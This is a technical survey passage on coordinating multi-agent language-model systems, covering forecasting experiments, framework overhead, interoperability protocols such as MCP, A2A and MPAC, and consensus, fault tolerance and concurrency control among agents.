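Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster says 70% for 50 of them, of which 40 happen, and 30% for the other 50, of which 10 happen. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each stated probability is 0.1 away from the actual frequency, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The frequencies in the two groups, 80% and 20%, are each 0.3 away from the overall 50%, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17.

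The five designs were a pipeline from researcher to analyst to forecaster; the average of three independent forecasts; a coordinator with three specialists; a two-round debate; and a consensus group of three agents that revise their forecasts until they nearly agree.

| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
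| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Coordinator and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus group | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No two designs differed significantly. The clearest contrast, between the consensus group and the coordinator, had a *p*-value of 0.075, well above the threshold of 0.005 after correcting for ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to separate the consensus group from the rest, and about 2,500 to settle most of the other contrasts. On the questions that every design completed, the coordinator and the independent forecasts performed so similarly that even a million questions would not reliably tell them apart.

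The split suggests that forecasts discriminate less well when agents influence one another. The two designs in which agents repeatedly revised their forecasts after seeing their peers' had the lowest discrimination, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted before the experiment. They had also expected the coordinator to improve calibration, but it had the second-largest calibration error, after the consensus group.

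A few questions can change the ranking. One question, about the price of crude oil in April, resolved yes. The independent agents gave yes an average probability of 58%, while the debaters lowered their estimate to 12% as they debated. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.18 and 0.77, and this difference accounts for more than half of the overall gap between the two designs.

The methods differ more clearly in cost than in score. The independent forecasts cost a third as much as the coordinator and scored about as well. With these questions and this software, users would have little reason to pay for the coordinator or the debate, though storing and reusing prompts more efficiently could narrow the cost gap.

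Every agent could also look up the Polymarket price, which scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the designs. With web search off, the agents had little to add. The study therefore mainly measures how well each design avoids making a good estimate worse, and the designs might rank differently on a task that requires agents to gather and combine new information.

### The software around the agents

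Even when agents use the same model and the same information, the software that runs them can distort a comparison. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested nine software frameworks. They kept the model fixed and varied the design, except in their planning tests, which covered ten models.

In one example, a planner, a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget agent arranged a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. LangGraph, a framework in which the developer fixes the order of work, needed four model calls and 138 input tokens. CrewAI, in which agents with assigned roles delegate to one another, needed seven calls and 2,677 input tokens, about 19 times as many. Part of this gap comes from delegation and part from how CrewAI handles tools, since each specialist must call the model again after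 every tool result.

Orogat and colleagues separated the effect of a coordination style from that of its software by writing a minimal version of Concordia, a framework built for social simulations. In Concordia, agents act on a shared environment, and a language model serving as game master decides what each action changes. The minimal version kept this structure but replaced the game master with ordinary code. It planned the trip in four model calls, the same number as LangGraph. Across the full tests, the slowest framework took 62 times as long as a direct call to the model. The minimal version showed that this delay came from the implementation, not the style.

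Formatting errors can also look like poor reasoning. Requiring agents to write their plans in a fixed format lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, because the software could not read plans that broke the format. Communication topology also matters. Large groups of agents coordinated successfully more than 90% of the time with a suitable topology and less than 30% with an unsuitable one. If one research team tests debate in one framework and another tests a coordinator in a different framework, the difference between their results may come mostly from the frameworks.

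### An experiment that would settle the ranking

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested a market in which agents traded with one another. People and trading bots set the Polymarket prices. The closest test of bidding against central assignment, by Fradkin and Krishnan, used 50 tasks and could not distinguish the market's performance from that of a router using the same models. Also missing is a test of peer-to-peer exchange with a task queue and a shared log, the form that has done best elsewhere. The existing evidence is therefore not enough to rank all four styles.

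A better experiment would run seven designs in the same software with the same models:

1. a single agent that can summarise its notes and restart with a fresh context;
2. an independent vote;
3. debate;
4. a central coordinator;
5. peer-to-peer exchange with claimed tasks and a shared log;
6. a market in which agents bid for tasks and bear the cost of failure;
7. a central router that sees the same bids but assigns the work by its own judgement.

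Comparing the market with the router would show whether prices add anything beyond the information in the bids. Identical agents gain little from trading, so the models and tools should vary within each team, with the same mix in every design. The single agent should also have access to all of these models and tools.

The tasks should vary in whether the work divides into separate parts and whether the agents all start with the same evidence or each hold a different piece. Every team would get the same evidence, split in the same way, while the single agent would hold all of it. Comparing each team's score with the single agent's would show how much the team loses by having to share. The researchers would run each design at several fixed budgets that count every token, including the messages agents read, and plot success against tokens used. They could use this plot to answer both questions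 about computation.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than those so far. Suppose two designs attempt the same tasks and exactly one succeeds on 20% of them. Detecting a gap of five percentage points in their success rates with 80% power would take about 630 tasks. Seven designs make 21 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the number to about 1,200 for each type of task. Each design would also need several runs per task, because the same system can score differently between runs, as Fradkin and Krishnan's market did.

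## Interoperability: whether agents built by different parties can work together

In the comparisons above, each research team connected all the agents itself, so the agents could always exchange messages. The vendors in the workshop example can't count on this. If ten agents from ten companies each need a custom connection to every other, developers must build 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 connections. With a common standard, each company builds one. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), common protocols are meant to spare businesses this custom work. But agents that can exchange messages may still misunderstand one another or pursue conflicting goals.

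### What agents have to share

Agents from different companies need four things in common:

- *A connection.* Each agent's software must be able to send messages that the others' software can read.
- *Discovery.* An agent needs to know which other agents are available, what they can do and whom they represent.
- *Meaning.* The sender and the recipient must interpret a message in the same way. "04/06" fails here, although it arrives intact.
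- *Rules for commitments and conflicts.* The agents need to know when an offer becomes binding, and what happens if two of them try to change the same thing.

How much of each they need depends on how they coordinate.

| Layer | Debate | Market | Peer-to-peer exchange | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Plain text | Bids in a format that all sides accept | Messages or shared state open to every agent | A link from the coordinator to each worker |
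| Discovery | A fixed list of debaters | A way for bidders to join and prove their identity | A current list of agents and their tasks | The coordinator's list of workers and skills |
| Meaning | A common question and answer format | Contract terms and a unit of account | Agreed descriptions of tasks and their status | Clear instructions and result formats |
| Commitments and conflicts | A vote or a judge | Binding awards, settlement and penalties | A rule for conflicting actions | The coordinator's decision |

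Debate requires the least compatibility between agents of the three methods, because a program can copy one model's answer into another's prompt even if different companies made the models. Researchers built the mixed teams that overturned more wrong majorities this way.

A market needs much more, because even a price can be ambiguous. Suppose one venue bids 2,800 euros including 20% tax, and another bids 2,500 before tax. The second bid looks cheaper but comes to 3,000 euros with tax. The buyer also has to know who made the bid, whether it is binding, how to pay and who bears the loss if the venue cancels.

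Peer agents can understand every message and still make conflicting decisions. If the travel and catering agents both read that 500 euros remain in the budget and each spends all of it, the workshop goes 500 euros over budget. A coordinator could prevent this by approving one purchase at a time, but peers need a rule they have all accepted.

### FIPA and the attempt to standardise meaning

Earlier researchers tried to standardise what messages meant. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two of these efforts, KQML, a 1990s language for agents, and the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), whose specification dates from 2002. In both, each message has a labelled type, such as a question or an answer, separate from its content, so software can tell a request from a promise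 without interpreting prose. A FIPA message can also specify the vocabulary its content uses, the conversation it belongs to and a deadline for replies. FIPA also standardised whole sequences of messages, including a version of the contract net.

FIPA defined message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that informs another of a booking is supposed to believe that the booking exists and to want the recipient to believe it too. Critics objected that nobody can check the beliefs of an agent that another party built.

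Many later researchers preferred to define messages by their public effects. If the room agent accepts an offer of 2,800 euros, it commits to pay, whatever it privately believes. Both sides can check the record to see whether it paid. This approach suits language-model agents better, since even their developers cannot reliably read their beliefs.

### The Model Context Protocol: from agent to tool

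The two most widely used protocols standardise connection and discovery, and mostly leave agents to interpret the content themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server, such as a hotel's booking system, can offer tools to call, resources to read and reusable prompts. The agent's software fetches a list of these, and the model chooses a tool and supplies its inputs.

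Each tool has a schema, which describes the inputs it accepts. If a booking tool requires dates in the order year, month, day, the room agent cannot pass on "04/06" unchanged. It has to choose between 4 June and 6 April, and it may choose wrongly.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026. Every request now carries its own protocol version and client information, so any copy of a server can answer it without access to earlier requests (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). If an application needs to remember something between calls, a tool can return an identifier for the model to pass back later. The project has since moved to two releases a year. The next is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals that are not ready by then will wait for a later release (Model Context Protocol Blog, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

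MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, after a fourfold increase during the year. But automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of agents that use MCP is unknown.

### One Agent2Agent task, from card to result

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for delegating work between agents. An agent that uses it does not have to reveal its tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the process, which would work as follows for the workshop's room:

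1. **Discovery.** The venue publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, how to log in, and the types of connection it accepts, in order of preference. The organiser's agent uses the first type that it supports.
2. **Request.** The organiser's agent sends a message asking for a room for twenty people on 04/06.
3. **Task.** The venue's agent can reply at once or create a task with its own identity number. It can also reject the task, or pause it to ask for more information.
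4. **Progress.** The organiser's agent can check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or have notifications sent to a web address.
5. **Result.** The venue's agent returns an artifact, in this case a booking confirmation, and marks the task as completed. Any further request needs a new task.

If the venue's agent books 6 April, both agents have still followed the protocol. The venue's agent could have paused the task to ask which month the organiser meant, but only if it had noticed the ambiguity. The organiser's agent could have sent the date as structured data, but A2A has no standard fields for a room booking, so the two companies would first have had to agree on their own.

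Developers can also connect agents through MCP by presenting one agent as a tool that another can call. Predoaia and colleagues compared the two approaches by building the same system with each protocol. A coordinating agent asked a second agent to write a data model. A third checked the model's syntax, a fourth checked the model against the user's request, and rejected drafts went back for another attempt.

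| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination feature used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps to delegate one piece of work | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements fully met, of 7 | 5 | 6 |

A2A met the extra requirement of supporting conversations of several turns, in which an agent can ask for clarification and then continue the same task. With MCP, developers have to build this themselves. Both systems connected agents written in Java and Python, but one team wrote all the agents and fixed the order of work. The study therefore measures development effort and cannot show how well agents from separate companies would interpret one another's messages.

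### Versions and adoption in late 2026

A2A's developers finalised version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026. Google had given the project to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation had 305 member organisations in October, according to a press release (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Many organisations support A2A, but it is harder to establish how many use it. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and lists production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both figures can be true, because an organisation can support a standard without using it.

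Two companies that both use A2A may also run different versions of it. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) describe the August upgrade from version 0.3 to 1.0 as a breaking change, while Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* states that the company's interface still uses 0.3. A client that supports only 0.3 gets an error when it contacts an agent that offers only 1.0. The developer can prevent this by supporting both versions and listing them on the agent's card.

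Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect three specialist agents to its internal assistant, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The connection worked, but the protocol did not pass on the identity of the person asking, which an agent may need to decide what that person is allowed to see. It also carried too little information about an answer's sources for a second person to check the answer. Eon would still choose A2A again over writing a separate connection for each agent.

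Markets also need a way to handle payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has users sign a statement of what their agents may buy, which gives a seller evidence of the agent's authority. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, launched the same year by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, handles checkout between a shopper's agent and a merchant. With x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website can respond to a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a payment attached. These protocols can help establish who authorised a payment and whether it went through, but an agent can still make an authorised payment for the wrong thing, such as a room booked for the wrong day.

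### Whether A2A supports peers

Researchers disagree about whether A2A suits agents of equal standing. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, argue that A2A assumes a single principal, with one agent delegating work to others under its authority and settling any disagreement. They give the example of two engineers whose agents edit the same code. Neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent, so nobody has the authority to delegate.

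Other writers treat A2A as a protocol for peers. Adimulam and colleagues write that agents can use it to negotiate and delegate, either directly or through a coordinator, though in their design a coordinator supervises the exchanges. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, imagines a shop whose inventory agent loses access to the central database and uses A2A to negotiate with the warehouses' agents. Goujon sets a target for peers to reach consensus within half a second in 95% of cases, but has not tested whether real agents can meet it.

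The claim that A2A assumes a single principal is too strong. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent delegates work to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with, and an agent can reject any task it receives. Two companies' agents could send tasks to each other, with equal rights to ask and refuse. But Qian and colleagues are right about conflicts, because A2A has no rule for deciding between two agents with equal authority that want to change the same file.

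### MPAC: announcing a change before making it

MPAC, the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, adds such rules. Its 21 message types cover joining a session, announcing plans, making changes, handling conflicts and deciding who may resolve them. In one demonstration, Alice's agent wanted to fix a security fault in two files, and Bob's wanted to remove duplicated code from the same two files and a third. The process went like this:

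1. Each agent announced its goal and the files it planned to change.
2. A coordinating program compared the lists and reported an overlap on two files.
3. Both agents proposed that the security fix should go first.
4. Alice's agent made its change. Bob's agent then submitted work based on the old files, and the program rejected it because the files no longer matched.
5. Bob's agent read the new files, redid its work and submitted it again.

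If the agents had not agreed, either could have referred the dispute to an arbiter chosen in advance. If no decision had come by the deadline, the program would have blocked further changes to the disputed files.

All changes go through the coordinating program, though it does not plan the work or give orders. If it fails, the agents have to stop making changes until it recovers. MPAC thus gives the principals equal authority but relies on a single point of failure, which supporters of peer-to-peer exchange hope to avoid.

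The program also finds only the overlaps that agents declare. Suppose the room agent announces that it will book a room, and the travel agent announces that it will buy flights. Their lists have nothing in common, so the program would not detect that one is planning for April and the other for June. It could detect this only if both agents listed the workshop's date as something their plans would affect.

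In a timed test, three Claude agents reviewed a set of code changes affecting three connected modules. They worked first one after another, with people passing information between them, and then in parallel using MPAC.

| | One after another | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| Time the agents spent on decisions, added together | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| Time lost to waiting and rework, added together | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

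MPAC was 4.8 times as fast, but this was a single run, and its agents also worked in parallel, while those in the first version took turns. Taking turns would have required 63 seconds even with no waiting or rework, so much of the gain came from working in parallel. A third version, with the agents working in parallel but without MPAC, would have shown how much the announcements and conflict reports contributed. The test measured only time, so the reviews may also have differed in quality.

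Qian and colleagues also wrote two separate versions of the software, in Python and TypeScript, which exchanged 14 messages with no difference in format. This is good evidence that the message format is clear, but the same researchers wrote both versions and the specification, so they already knew what each message was supposed to mean.

### The Ripple Effect Protocol: sharing how a decision would change

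MPAC deals with overlapping plans. Agents can also do badly as a group when their plans do not overlap, if each plan depends on what the other agents will do next. In the *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), agents therefore report their decisions along with "sensitivities", which describe how those decisions would change if conditions did. For example, a shop's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.

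Each agent combines its neighbours' sensitivities to adjust a value that guides its next decision, such as its target stock:

new target = old target + combined adjustment.

For example, if an agent's target is 100 units and its two neighbours' signals point to changes of +12 and −4, averaging them gives a new target of 104. When the signals are in words, a language model can combine them. If the whole group has to settle on one value, the protocol takes the median. With preferred ticket prices of $8, $12 and $30, the group would settle on $12, and the person who preferred $30 could not raise the price by naming a higher figure.

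Chopra and colleagues tested this in three games:

- *A supply chain.* Customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. Total costs were $4,251 with sensitivities and $7,300 without, and orders settled within 3–4 rounds instead of more than 10. Sensitivities expressed as numbers instead of words gave a cost of $4,680.
- *A shared fishery.* Twelve companies' agents chose how many boats to send out. A measure of sustainability was 25.2% higher with sensitivities. The fish population still declined, but stayed above the critical level for two more seasons.
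- *A cinema outing.* Twenty agents had to agree on a time and price. Agreement reached 70–75% with sensitivities, compared with at most 35% without.

The paper calls the comparison system "A2A", but that system's agents only exchanged decisions and explanations in free text, so the results do not show that the new protocol beats Agent2Agent. The two protocols could work together, with Agent2Agent carrying the sensitivities. It is also unclear how much the sensitivities contributed to the cinema result, because the researchers report that both systems used the same consensus rule but also describe the comparison system as having no way to align the whole group.

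Every agent ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and each setting had only three to five trials. The protocol also relies on agents being honest and cooperative. It therefore suits agents with a common goal better than agents that bargain for different owners and have reason to hide how they would respond to a higher price.

### LLM-X: an exchange for offers

In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built an exchange on which personal agents could negotiate using the contract net protocol. Before delivering a message, a gateway checks its format and the sender's identity. A policy determines whether the agent calling for proposals takes the first valid offer or waits for more.

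The agents in the tests were simple Python programs that did not use a language model. Lorenzoni and colleagues tried groups of 5, 9 and 12 bidders, and ran the largest for 12 hours. The largest group completed 806 rounds with 9,672 offers, and messages took about 6 milliseconds on average, with no sign of slowing down. The exchange issued 1,612 calls for proposals, but twelve offers in each of the 806 rounds account for all 9,672, so about half the calls seem to have received no offers.

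The test shows that the exchange can deliver messages steadily for hours, but it shows little about negotiation. In the two-minute tests of the policy that waits for every offer, the caller never accepted or rejected one. Real language models would also take seconds to write an offer, might misread a call or break the required format, and would have to judge whether a deal was good.

### The missing test between vendors

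None of these experiments combined language-model agents from different companies. MPAC, the Ripple Effect Protocol and Anthropic's Project Deal market used only Claude models. Predoaia and colleagues used one open model, and LLM-X used none. Such tests may make coordination look easier than it is, since earlier experiments found that leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with one another.

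Checking the format of messages would not reveal whether recipients misread them. Suppose every message is valid but recipients misread 2% of them. A job that takes 20 messages then has only a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of avoiding any misreading.

A better test would have several companies build agents from a published standard without seeing one another's code. Researchers could compare four kinds of group:

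| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | The usual laboratory test | Shows the effect of mixing models |
| Separate developers | Shows the effect of developing agents separately | A full test between vendors |

All the groups would attempt the same tasks, with the same information and tools. The tasks should include ambiguous dates, prices with and without tax, and two agents that want the same resource. For each task, the researchers would record whether messages arrived in a valid format, whether recipients understood them as intended, whether the agents' actions were compatible, and whether the task succeeded. They would also need to measure how well each model does in a group of its own copies, so that they don't mistake differences in ability for misunderstandings.

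Running the test with each style of coordination would show which style's performance drops most when the agents come from different companies. Debate's should drop least, because it needs only text and a common question. The performance of markets and peer-to-peer groups could drop more, because their agents must also interpret contract terms or task descriptions the same way and follow the same rules when their plans conflict.

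## Consistency: whether agents reach compatible decisions, and do so again

Agents from different companies can all follow a protocol correctly and still book different dates. They may fail to settle on one answer, take actions that clash, or succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. A coordination style that prevents one of these problems may not prevent the others.

### Agreement when an agent is faulty

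The classic theory of agreement allows for the worst kind of fault. A Byzantine agent can send anything, including different messages to different recipients. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, where generals camped around a city must settle on one plan although some may be traitors. With ordinary unsigned messages, *N* agents can be sure of agreeing despite *B* faulty ones only if

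*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

A group therefore needs at least four agents to reach agreement when one is faulty. To see why three are too few, suppose an organiser's agent sends the workshop date to a room agent and a travel agent, which then tell each other what they received. The room agent received "4 June", but the travel agent reports "6 April". Either the travel agent is lying or the organiser's agent sent two different dates, and the room agent cannot tell which. It must follow the organiser's agent in case that agent is honest. The travel agent must do the same, so if the organiser's agent is faulty, the room and travel agents book different dates.

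Adding a catering agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients tells the other two which date it received, then adopts the majority date among the three it now has.

| Faulty agent | Dates each honest recipient ends up with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent, which lies about the date it received | 4 June, 4 June, 6 April | Room and catering agents choose 4 June |
| Organiser's agent, which sent "6 April" to the travel agent only | 4 June, 4 June, 6 April | All three recipients choose 4 June |

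If the organiser's agent sent three different dates, all the recipients would have the same three and could fall back on a default chosen in advance. This takes 9 messages, while tolerating two faulty agents takes a group of seven and 156 messages. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit on faulty agents, because the travel agent could no longer pass off an invented date as the organiser's.

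The procedure makes honest agents agree, but it cannot ensure that their decision is correct. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they did not try to define what counts as a bad plan.

### Language models that cannot settle on a number

The theory shows that a suitable procedure exists, and assumes that honest agents follow it exactly. Language-model agents told only to reach agreement must work out their own procedure. In March 2026, Berdoz and colleagues tested how well such agents reach agreement. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents had the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

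With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Many groups ran out of time. Even with no faulty agents present, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% when the prompt did not mention them to 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. Adding Byzantine agents lowered success further, mainly by stalling the group. They rarely caused it to stop on an invalid result.

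These were small models. Much stronger models agreed almost every time in the AgentsNet benchmark, though they only had to choose between 0 and 1.

Anand and Pappas (2026) replied in June, in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, that a classical filter can restore agreement. Before an agent sees the proposals, a program sorts them and removes the *B* lowest and *B* highest. For example, with *B* = 1, the proposals 2, 20, 21, 23 and 49 become 20, 21 and 23. The language model then chooses its next number from what remains. A faulty agent that proposes an extreme number has no effect, and to avoid removal it must propose a number close to the honest values.

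They tested 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B on a complete graph, a topology in which every agent can message every other. The filter raised agreement to nearly 100%. It also worked when the designers overestimated the number of faulty agents and removed six values from each end:

| Faulty agents | Agreement without a filter | Agreement with a filter set for six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
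| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The first row suggests that the filter not only blocks sabotage but also reduces disagreement, because it leaves the agents with a few numbers near the middle.

This test was easier than the one by Berdoz and colleagues because the group did not have to decide when to stop, and any shared number counted, even one that no agent had started with. The faulty agents were also instructed to push towards the extremes, the values that the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers inside the honest agents' range. On a second topology, in which not all agents were linked, the filter added little because agreement was already high.

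### Filtering answers written in words

Arguments can't be ordered from lowest to highest as numbers can, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its neighbours' answers. The agent drops up to a set number of answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. They compared this with a method that trusts the confidence each sender reports. In groups of seven, one agent always gave misleading answers with a reported confidence of 100%. On 30 commonsense questions, the accuracy of the strong honest agents fell from 85% to 17% when they trusted reported confidence, but only from 83% to 82% when they scored the answers themselves. The filter preserved these agents' accuracy but did not improve it. It also relies on agents being able to recognise a bad answer.

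Agents can also give the same verdict for incompatible reasons, which automatic filters struggle to detect. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to screen out corrupted reasoning, but honest agents' explanations differed more from one another than the corrupted ones differed from the norm. A stricter output format cut the variation among honest explanations twenty-fold and made filtering feasible.

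They also found that their own protocol let faulty agents change the verdict. Eight honest agents split 5–3 in favour of calling the evidence insufficient. Two faulty agents joined the minority to make it 5–5, the tie-break rule chose the minority's verdict, and the protocol certified the result as valid. Requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote fixed the problem.

Even a real majority may not last. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three agents that answered 17, 17 and 13, then 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's work. The right answer was 13, so stopping at the first majority would have returned 17. Their protocol waits until enough agents have supported an answer for a set number of rounds. However, agents that conform to one another can also support a wrong answer round after round.

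Debate tends to produce agreement, but that is weak evidence that the answer is right. Peers need either a fixed procedure or a filter to reach compatible decisions. A central coordinator or an auctioneer avoids this problem by deciding for everyone, provided that everyone understands the decision the same way. If a coordinator sends "04/06" to three agents, one may read it as April 6 and the others as June 4. Comparing the messages would not reveal the mismatch because they are identical, so the agents would have to compare the dates they intend to book.

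### Two agents and one room

Even agents that agree on the date can overwrite each other's bookings. Suppose the workshop's room agent and a sales team's agent both want the same hall on 4 June. Each checks the calendar, finds the hall free, spends a minute comparing prices and writes its booking. The second entry replaces the first, and neither agent gets an error message. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to the same shared entry at once, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

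Database engineers call this a lost update. In *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are of this kind. Language models make these failures more likely because an agent may think for minutes between reading the calendar and writing to it, while the write takes milliseconds.

Each coordination style has its own way of deciding who gets the hall:

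| Method | What prevents a double booking | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock (peer-to-peer exchange) | The calendar lets only one agent at a time check and book | Others wait while the holder thinks; two agents can each hold something the other needs |
| Auction award (market) | One auctioneer names one winner | The winner may fail to get flights or catering for the same day |
| Signed contract (bargaining) | Nothing, unless the venue also checks a single calendar | The venue can sign twice, though the contract can say who pays |
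| Assignment (central coordination) | One coordinator gives the hall to one agent | Agents outside its authority can still book the hall |

Three of the four methods settle each decision through a single calendar, auctioneer or coordinator, and the other agents cannot undo it. The fourth, a contract, binds only the parties that sign it. It can compensate the agent that loses the hall, but it cannot make room for both events. Debate itself includes none of these methods, so two agents could agree on who should have the hall while a third books it.

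### What it costs to prevent clashes

Locks work well in databases, where each operation takes milliseconds, but agents can hold them for minutes, as happened at Cursor. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared locks with two alternatives in *CoAgent*. They built ten pairs of tasks that were likely to clash and ran each pair ten times under every method. In one pair, agent A had to repair services running a faulty version of some software, while agent B had to make a test copy of one of those services.

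Without any coordination, agent A listed the faulty services before the test copy existed, and agent B copied the service before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version because B had acted on information that went out of date. Telling the agents to stay out of each other's files would not have helped, since they never changed the same thing.

| Method | What happened to agent B | Time | Result |
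|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Worked alone | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | Copied the faulty version | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | Got stuck with A, then lost its work and started again | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Check at the end | Failed the check and redid everything | 63.7 s | Correct |
| Notify and repair | Learned of A's change and corrected one setting | 32.8 s | Correct |

Across all ten pairs, uncoordinated agents got only 13% of runs right. Compared with running one agent at a time, locks were 4% faster, while checking at the end was 7% slower and used 83% more tokens. Lyu and colleagues' notification method was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and came within five percentage points of its accuracy. Where the method fell short, an agent received the notice but wrongly judged that it did not matter.

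The notification method has no agent in charge, but software ranks the agents by priority at the start. If a lower-priority agent makes a change too early, the software undoes it and applies the changes in order of priority. The software delays actions that cannot be undone, such as payments, until every higher-priority agent has finished. For the workshop, that would include paying any non-refundable venue deposit.

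### When agents need no coordination at all

Some work needs none of these protections. The CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity) gives a test for which. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program *P* monotonic if, for any two sets of inputs *S* and *T*,

*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

The CALM theorem states that a program can give consistent results across many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more information can add conclusions but never overturn one. The machines may still exchange data, but they never need to wait for confirmation that they have received everything.

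For example, an agent can safely conclude that "at least one venue costs under 3,000 euros" as soon as it finds one, since no later message can make that false. Concluding that "nobody has booked the hall" or "500 euros remain in the budget" is unsafe, because a later message may report a booking or an expense. Conclusions about what has not happened, or how much is left, generally require coordination.

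Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the difference with an online shopping cart. Several servers can record added items in any order and combine their lists later. Checkout is harder, because an item that reaches a server after checkout will be missing from the order. The shopper's browser can solve this by sending a list of every update made before checkout, so that each server can wait for any updates it hasn't received. A similar list of expected reports would help language-model agents that have to pool their information. Agents in the SILO-BENCH experiments often submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, and could have used such a list to see which reports were missing.

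The theorem also sorts the coordination styles by what they have to protect:

- *Peer-to-peer exchange.* Adding findings to a shared log is monotonic if nobody edits old entries. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, uses this to explain why agents can share an append-only notebook without locks. Claiming a task is not monotonic. DeLM, the leaderless coding system, fits this division: agents add to its log freely, but only the first claim on a task counts.
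- *Auctions.* A later bid can overturn "this is the highest bid", so an auction needs a deadline or another way to close.
- *Debate.* Agents withdraw earlier answers, so the group needs a rule for when an answer becomes final.
- *Central coordination.* The coordinator can make the decisions that must not change, but it adds needless cost if it also supervises work that only accumulates.

In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) describes such final decisions as commitments, which rule out possibilities that later events might otherwise have allowed. Locks or consensus procedures can enforce them. A designer can use the theory to identify which commitments a task requires and coordinate only those.

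Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, tested this idea on language-model agents. Three models attempted ten tasks, ten times each, with and without a central coordinator. Without one, agents produced valid results in 90–100% of runs on four tasks with independent parts, such as a security audit. On four tasks that divided a shared resource, such as a budget or staff, all three models failed in every run. Adding a coordinator fixed most of these failures but took 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens.

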